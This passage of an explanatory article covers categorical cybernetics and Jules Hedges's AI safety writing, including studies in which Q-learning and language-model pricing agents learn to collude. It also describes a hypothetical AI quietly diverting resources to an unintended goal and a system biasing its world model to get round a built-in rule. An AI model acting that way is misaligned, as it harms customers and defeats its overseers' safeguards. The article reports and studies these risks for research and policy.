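Composing optics gives each entry in the "stay" and "move" columns, but it does not choose between the columns. The choice at step 3 needs the estimates for both A and B, but the backward pass receives only the estimate for the state that the forward pass reached. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, confirmed that no optic gives the policy improvement step in this way. They instead put the choice of policy in the forward pass of a larger lens that turns the learner's current estimates into a policy.

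The backward pass of this larger lens corrects the estimates, and can use both existing estimates and data from the environment to do so. Many reinforcement learning methods differ mainly in which of these they use. Dynamic programming, which includes value iteration, has a perfect model of the environment and needs only the existing estimates. Monte Carlo methods have no model and average the total payoffs they observe. Temporal difference methods add a few observed payoffs to an existing estimate of the rest. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network.

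Neither paper uses optics to prove that these algorithms converge, which is what makes them useful. The usual proof that value iteration converges defines a distance between value functions and shows that each update shrinks it. In 2022 Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto did not know whether such a distance exists for optics in general, and in 2024 they left the details to future work. Their approach also assumes discrete time steps, so continuous-time control remains a problem.

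### A chain rule for beliefs

Bayes' rule describes how to update a belief about a cause after seeing its effect. In 2019 Hedges conjectured that if a process has several steps, this update can be done one step at a time. Toby Smithe proved the conjecture within months and wrote up the proof in a preprint, *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* (2020). Braithwaite, Hedges and Smithe published the result in *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference* (2023).

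Their introductory example is a device that reports whether a hidden die roll is even or odd, but is wrong 10% of the time. One can split it into a step f, which finds whether the roll is even, and a step g, which reports the result with that error rate. Suppose the device reports "even".

1. Run the prior belief forwards. A fair die is even half the time, so the prior for g is 50% even and 50% odd.
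2. Invert g. Given the report, the roll was even with probability 0.9.
3. Invert f. Share the 0.9 equally among 2, 4 and 6, and the remaining 0.1 among 1, 3 and 5.

Each even number gets probability 0.3 and each odd number about 0.033, which is what Bayes' rule gives for the whole device at once. In symbols, if π is the prior and f;g means f followed by g, the inverses satisfy

(f;g)†_π = g†_{π;f} ; f†_π

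where † marks the inverse and π;f is the belief after step f. Beliefs about causes run forwards and corrections run backwards, as in backpropagation. Bayes' rule does not define an update after an event of probability zero, so the formula needs a technical qualification for such events. Braithwaite and colleagues handle them by restricting the inverse to observations that the prior allows.

The rule is exact for steps in sequence but not for processes that run side by side. *AutoBayes* (Smithe and Perin, 2025) points out that if two dice tend to land on the same number, updating beliefs about each die separately loses this connection.

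### Learning to infer and to predict

Computing exact inverses is often too slow, so programs adjust the parameters of an approximate inverse to reduce a loss, which measures how far the approximation is from the correct answer. Smithe worked out how to define this loss for part of a larger model by borrowing the concept of a context from compositional game theory. Each part's context consists of a prior and a continuation, which describes how the rest of the model turns the part's prediction into an observation.

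In a 2024 post for the CyberCat Institute, Hedges makes two conjectures with Smithe about what happens when the parts learn in this way. The first concerns a model that predicts in two steps, both of which stay fixed while their inverses are trained. Training the inverse of the earlier step depends on the current inverse of the later step, but not the other way round. One can therefore train the later inverse fully and then the earlier one, and Hedges considers it easy to prove that this works. They conjecture that training both at the same time without coordinating them also works, which would let many computers share the job.

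The second conjecture is that if the system also learns its predictions, it may never reach true beliefs, even in an unchanging environment. The prior for the later step comes from the earlier step's predictions, which now keep shifting. Hedges regards this as another case of emergence. They hope it might also produce something useful, and their proposal for general intelligence starts from that hope.

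Both conjectures appear to be open. The closest later result is in *AutoBayes*, from the company VERSES, where Smithe and Perin prove that losses compose. The loss of a two-step model is the loss of the later step plus the expected loss of the earlier one. The gradients used in training generally do not compose, because adjusting the earlier step can change the later step's prior, and adjusting the later step can change what the earlier step has to explain.

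If predictions are fixed, the first of these effects disappears, which fits the difference between the two conjectures but proves neither. A program that follows slightly wrong gradients may still reach the right answer. Smithe and Perin suggest that software could account for the missing terms, though they had not yet built such software.

### New results or new descriptions

One can object that categorical cybernetics only redescribes backpropagation, value iteration and Bayes' rule, which all existed before it. Hedges partly agrees. In the 2024 post they write that the Bayesian chain rule is "definitely not new", although they and Smithe could not find it written down in one place. The two papers on reinforcement learning present no faster algorithm. In 2019, Hedges and Wolfram Barfuss wrote a program that used open games to solve a model of emissions cuts and climate collapse. It reproduced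 results that Barfuss had already obtained in other software.

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto consider it "strong evidence" for their approach that so many learning algorithms fit it. This seems too strong, because they adjusted the framework to fit the algorithms. Many algorithms revise one entry of a table at a time, and such updates do not come directly from optics, so they redefined the update to return only the change to the table. The redefinition was not arbitrary, though, because deep reinforcement learning needs it anyway. The framework also cannot describe everything, since policy improvement does not fit it.

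Ideas have moved between fields. Hedges says that they finally understood coplay by comparing it with backpropagation, and the context of an open game gave Smithe a way to define losses for parts of a statistical model. Smithe and Perin want to use this so that researchers don't have to derive a new loss by hand for every complex model. The mathematics is also still developing in game theory, where *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) builds on lenses and selection functions. Theorists have gained from this work, but its benefits for people who train models will remain unproven until somebody builds the software and compares it with existing tools. In 2024 Hedges was still planning the first small prototypes for inference.

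They have also been designing a programming language for two-way processes since that year, in a series of posts on the CyberCat Institute website called *Foundations of Bidirectional Programming*. Its core is a small "kernel language" in which every program is an optic. Programmers would write in a more familiar language of step-by-step commands, which a compiler would translate into the kernel language and then into code a computer can run.

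## Hedges on AI safety, 2023 to 2026

Hedges's writing on AI safety is part of their work at the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics, which they co-founded. The group started in 2022 as a network of researchers (CyberCat Institute, 2025, *What Is the CyberCat Institute?*). In 2023 it turned the open game engine into a company, 20squares, whose money helped set up the Institute as a non-profit in 2024. Hedges wanted a place where people from different fields could work together more easily than in a university. The Institute also incubates companies and plans to launch one or two a year.

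Hedges did not mention AI safety when they set out the CyberCat Institute's subject in 2022. The Institute now describes its mission on its home page as developing theory and software "for governing systems that learn and make decisions". Three posts from the winter of 2023–24 show how it came to this subject.

### Decisions that only look independent

The first post, the CyberCat Institute's *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity*, appeared in December 2023 and is about software that sets prices and manages supply chains. The Institute argued that AI undermines economists' usual assumption that each company decides for itself. Competitors may buy their software from the same supplier, as happens with airline pricing, or they may all consult a single model such as GPT-4.

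In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, suspects who decide independently both betray each other. But if one program advises both and always gives them the same answer, they can only both stay silent or both betray. A program that took this into account would recommend silence. If the suspects are instead two shops, and silence corresponds to setting a high price, their customers pay more. Parametrised lenses can represent such a situation by copying one parameter to both decisions.

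The Institute's main evidence came from much simpler programs. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers of similar products. Each seller used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that keeps a table with an estimate of long-term profit for every action a in every situation s. After each round, the program revises one entry:

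new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the discount factor. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs began by choosing prices at random and did so less and less often. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and a session normally ended when neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds.

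Calvano and colleagues measured collusion with an index:

(average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The index is 0 if the sellers earn what they would in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist. The average was between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the learning rate and how much the programs experimented. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. They had learned to punish a price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually return to the high price. When δ was only 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, the index fell to 0.16.

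The Institute added that in its own research the effect vanished when the programs trained independently. That research is evidently *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022). Zahn had worked on open games with Hedges for years, but Hedges is not an author. According to the CyberCat Institute's *Open Game Engine* page, the project used a reinforcement learning framework built on the engine.

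Eschenbaum and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning programs in a similar market, where the pairs reached an average index of 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the sellers' costs. When the researchers then matched programs that had not trained together, profits fell to the Nash level on average. Each program had learned a pattern of punishing and forgiving that suited its training partner, and new partners did not follow it.

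However, collusion largely returned if the programs kept learning with their new rivals, although this took so many rounds that it would probably be impractical in a real market. The original training had already taken over 2 million rounds on average. In another version, each program could see only its own last price, which forced the programs to learn simpler patterns, and in some markets collusion then survived the change of partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues concluded that the main danger may be firms coordinating the design of their algorithms, for example through a shared supplier. These exceptions therefore support the Institute's concern better than its own summary of the research does.

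Researchers still disagree about how much these simulations reveal about real markets. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) lists several doubts: collusion usually requires millions of rounds and similar programs on both sides, and the settings that produce it may earn a firm less than other settings it could choose. But in 2025 Friedrich and colleagues found that deep reinforcement learning agents can also learn to collude in a more complex market, where sellers have a fixed supply and a deadline, as with airline tickets.

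The Institute has a commercial interest in this subject. It has incubated a dynamic pricing engine whose first large client was an international airline. This gives its researchers practical knowledge of such software, but it could also make the venture a common supplier of the kind the 2023 post warned about.

### Language models that set prices

In 2023 the Institute thought that virtually nothing was known about how large language models make economic decisions, and it proposed to study this by simulation. The open game engine lets a modeller choose a different decision method for each player. The default is a numerical optimiser, but the developers had connected a Q-learning program and could connect a language model in the same way. They hoped to give regulators better evidence, and claimed they could build such models a hundred times faster and more cheaply than traditional methods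 allow. The post includes no measurements to support this.

Other researchers soon ran experiments of this kind. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They instructed the models in ordinary English to maximise long-term profit. Each model saw all past prices and its own sales, but not the formula for demand. Pairs of models quickly reached prices above the Nash level, even when the instructions mentioned that a lower price might sell more. When the instructions instead repeated the long-term goal, prices were higher still and profits were close to a monopolist's.

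Fish and colleagues also looked for a cause by resetting a simulation to an earlier point and replacing a model's written reasoning with a passage from another session about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. They report in the 2026 version of the paper that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2. The objection about millions of rounds does not apply to these models because they are already trained.

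The Institute was particularly concerned that competitors might share a model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers and the cheapest models from four companies. Each of 11 combinations of models had 20 runs of 200 rounds. When all four sellers used the same model, the results on the same index were as follows.

| Model used by all four sellers | Collusion index |
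|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 |
| GPT | none: prices drifted above even the monopoly level |

Taken together, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the single-model ones. Only the market with four different models had a significantly lower index than the average single-model market. Gemini opened with the highest prices and the others tended to follow, so markets that included it were more collusive than the single-model markets of the models in them. Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek when it shared a market with them, because they priced slightly below it.

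The choice of model therefore seems to matter more than whether competitors share one, and a rule forcing them to use different suppliers might achieve little. Lee used small models with their reasoning turned down as far as possible, so stronger models may behave differently. The paper also cites evidence from local German markets with two petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. It also cites a 2026 simulation by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which instructing language models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did. This result supports the Institute's interest in designing market rules rather than relying on instructions to the models.

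None of these experiments covers the last scenario in the 2023 post, in which a single AI with an unintended goal makes decisions for many companies. The AI could cause a deep recession by damaging supply chains, but this would also destroy the institutions that gave it power, and the Institute expected humanity to recover. The Institute considered it much worse if the AI quietly diverted resources towards its own goal over many years. Such concealment is plausible, since modern slavery persists in the production of consumer electronics and the US government secretly bought what it needed for the first nuclear weapons. These cases don't show how likely an AI is to acquire such a goal, which the Institute left readers to judge.

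### A bet on neural networks

In February 2024 Hedges proposed a way to build general intelligence, in the same CyberCat Institute post as the two conjectures about inference. The proposal concerns capability rather than safety, but it helps explain Hedges's later view of how an AI should learn about the world.

The system is a hierarchy of steps. Each step sends predictions down the hierarchy, making them more concrete, and infers causes from the observations coming up, which become more abstract as they rise. The final prediction, at the bottom, becomes a command. If the system predicts "my arm will rise", a motor lifts the arm to make the prediction true. Hedges credits this idea to the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The system also learns to predict the new observations with which the environment responds, and so acquires a world model, a representation of how the environment responds to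 actions. If several such systems share an environment, each has to model the others.

Hedges calls the method deep variational reinforcement learning. It uses neural networks ("deep") to approximate inferences that are too hard to compute exactly ("variational"), and it learns by acting. Hedges believes it is the only conceptually plausible route to general intelligence. They describe themself as a "hardcore connectionist", someone who expects neural networks to succeed without essential help from hand-written symbols and rules. They say none of their collaborators is as optimistic.

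Progress since then supports the general bet on neural networks. Fish and colleagues, for instance, describe "leaps" in capability, including mathematical reasoning, up to GPT-5.2. But companies built these language models by training networks on large amounts of text, without Hedges's hierarchy of predictions and inferences. Their success makes it harder to argue that only one route to general intelligence is plausible, unless one thinks language models cannot lead there. Newer models can also write and run code while working out an answer, so symbolic methods are at least useful to them.

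Hedges's own design remains untested. The University of Strathclyde lists a doctoral project under Hedges on "compositional free energy", funded by VERSES and due to run until January 2027. The project concerns mathematics that the design would need, since free energy is one of the loss functions that variational methods minimise.

### Preferences built into the architecture

Hedges made their most direct proposal for AI safety in the CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* in March 2024. It was a response to a new paper by Bruno Gavranović, a co-author of the work on parametrised lenses, and colleagues at Symbolica and Google DeepMind. Engineers already build some facts about data into a network's architecture. For example, a convolutional network handles a pattern the same way wherever it appears in a picture, regardless of the weights it learns in training. Gavranović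 and his colleagues used category theory to extend this approach to many other kinds of structure, such as the grammar of a programming language.

Hedges wanted to do something similar for a system's behaviour. An AI system has preferences, in their sense, if it chooses actions that bring about some states of the world and avoid others. It need not have intentions, so even a thermostat has preferences. An architecture has invariant preferences if every system trained on it acts on the designer's chosen preferences, no matter what it learns. Designers would prove this before training. Hedges saw the method as a first safeguard, to be followed by others such as supervising the finished system and interpreting its internal workings.

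A simple example, which is not from the post, shows what such a proof can achieve. A network controls a chemical tank beside a river, and can stop the inflow, let it run or open the drain. It gives each action a score z, and a standard final layer called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of action i = exp(zᵢ) / (sum of exp(zⱼ) over all actions j)

To forbid opening the drain, the designer leaves that action out of the sum and sets its probability to zero. Suppose training produces scores of 1, 2 and 3.

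| Action | Ordinary softmax | With the drain forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the inflow | 9% | 27% |
| Let it run | 24% | 73% |
| Open the drain | 67% | 0% |

The network's scores favour opening the drain, but it never does so. The one-line proof holds for any scores, and so for whatever the network has learned. But the designer wanted to keep the chemical out of the river. If the tank is full and the network lets the inflow run, the tank overflows and the chemical reaches the river anyway.

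To rule out the spill itself, the architecture needs a world model that predicts the result of each action. The final layer could then give zero probability to every action predicted to cause a spill, provided that at least one other action remains. This guarantees that the network never chooses such an action, but a spill could still occur if the gauge is stuck at half full.

Hedges points out that invariant preferences can only be as safe as the system's world model is accurate. They also worry that a system might systematically deceive itself for long-term gain, as many people do. Suppose the plant in the tank example earns more while the inflow runs. Training for profit could then favour a world model that underestimates the risk of overflow, because such a model lets the system keep the inflow running without breaking its rule.

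Hedges expected the project to begin by studying how the preferences that actions optimise relate to the loss that training optimises. They also suspected that preferences need a different kind of algebra from existing architectural constraints, because preferences concern a network's output rather than its input. The post pitched a project that had no funding at the time. It contains no theorem, and Hedges left the choice of good and bad outcomes to others. As of November 2025, the CyberCat Institute's *Archive of category 'AI safety'* contained nothing later.

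The paper that inspired Hedges helped Symbolica raise $30 million and led it to hire several category theorists, including Neil Ghani, who had helped develop open games. According to Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, Symbolica's founder later fired some of them after disagreements over the company's direction.

### Safeguarded AI

The problem of the world model is also central to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) under David "davidad" Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the environment behaves. A specification states what must hold there, possibly with a given probability. A proof certificate proves that a controller meets the specification in that world model, and a computer can check the proof efficiently. For the tank, the model would describe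 inflow, drainage and faulty gauges. The specification might limit the probability of a spill in any year, and the certificate would prove that a particular controller stays within that limit.

Safeguarded AI would check a controller against a model, whereas Hedges would constrain the network before it learns anything. Both guarantees fail if the world model is wrong in a way that matters. Hedges disagreed with Dalrymple about how to build the world model. Hedges called writing it by hand "an absolutely monumental task" and was more optimistic about learning it, using reinforcement learning with proofs of accuracy. They thought invariant preferences would be necessary in either case.

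The objection about labour is reasonable, but people can read and criticise an explicit model, which may not be true of a learned one. Hedges also did not say how to prove that a learned model of the real world is accurate. The choice was less stark than Hedges suggested, because an AI can do much of the writing and still produce an explicit model for people to inspect. ARIA's earlier plan, described on an ARIA page from April 2025, was for advanced AI to help experts build the models.

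Hedges's documented connection to the programme is indirect. Baez lists them among the people working for the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE), a non-profit company that ARIA supports. But ARIA's description of GLAIVE's project, which Baez quotes, lists Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs as leaders and André Videla and Dylan Braithwaite as team members, and does not mention Hedges. As of June 2026, Hedges is also not among the team leaders on ARIA's list of theory projects, though the list includes two of Hedges's co-authors, Matteo Capucci and Paweł Sobociński.

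The programme has changed direction since 2025. Baez (2025) reports in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* that 50 category theorists and software engineers met in August of that year to work on it. According to *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, Dalrymple later cut off all but a few of the theory teams from the main project and left them free to pursue their own work. One team had been due to integrate all the teams' mathematical languages, which would have been a huge job. By June 2026, ARIA had cancelled a plan to give £18 million to a non-profit for machine learning research, calling this part of a "strategic pivot". In August 2026, ARIA listed seven of the 22 theory projects as closed, including GLAIVE's.

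The original goal was a "gatekeeper" AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA now wants fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, including those that combine software with physical equipment. Supply chains are one test case. Ink & Switch's *SDCPNs*, part of a notebook for the programme, models an industrial gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory. This brings the programme closer to the economic systems the Institute wrote about in 2023, though its models describe physical operations rather than the incentives of competing firms.
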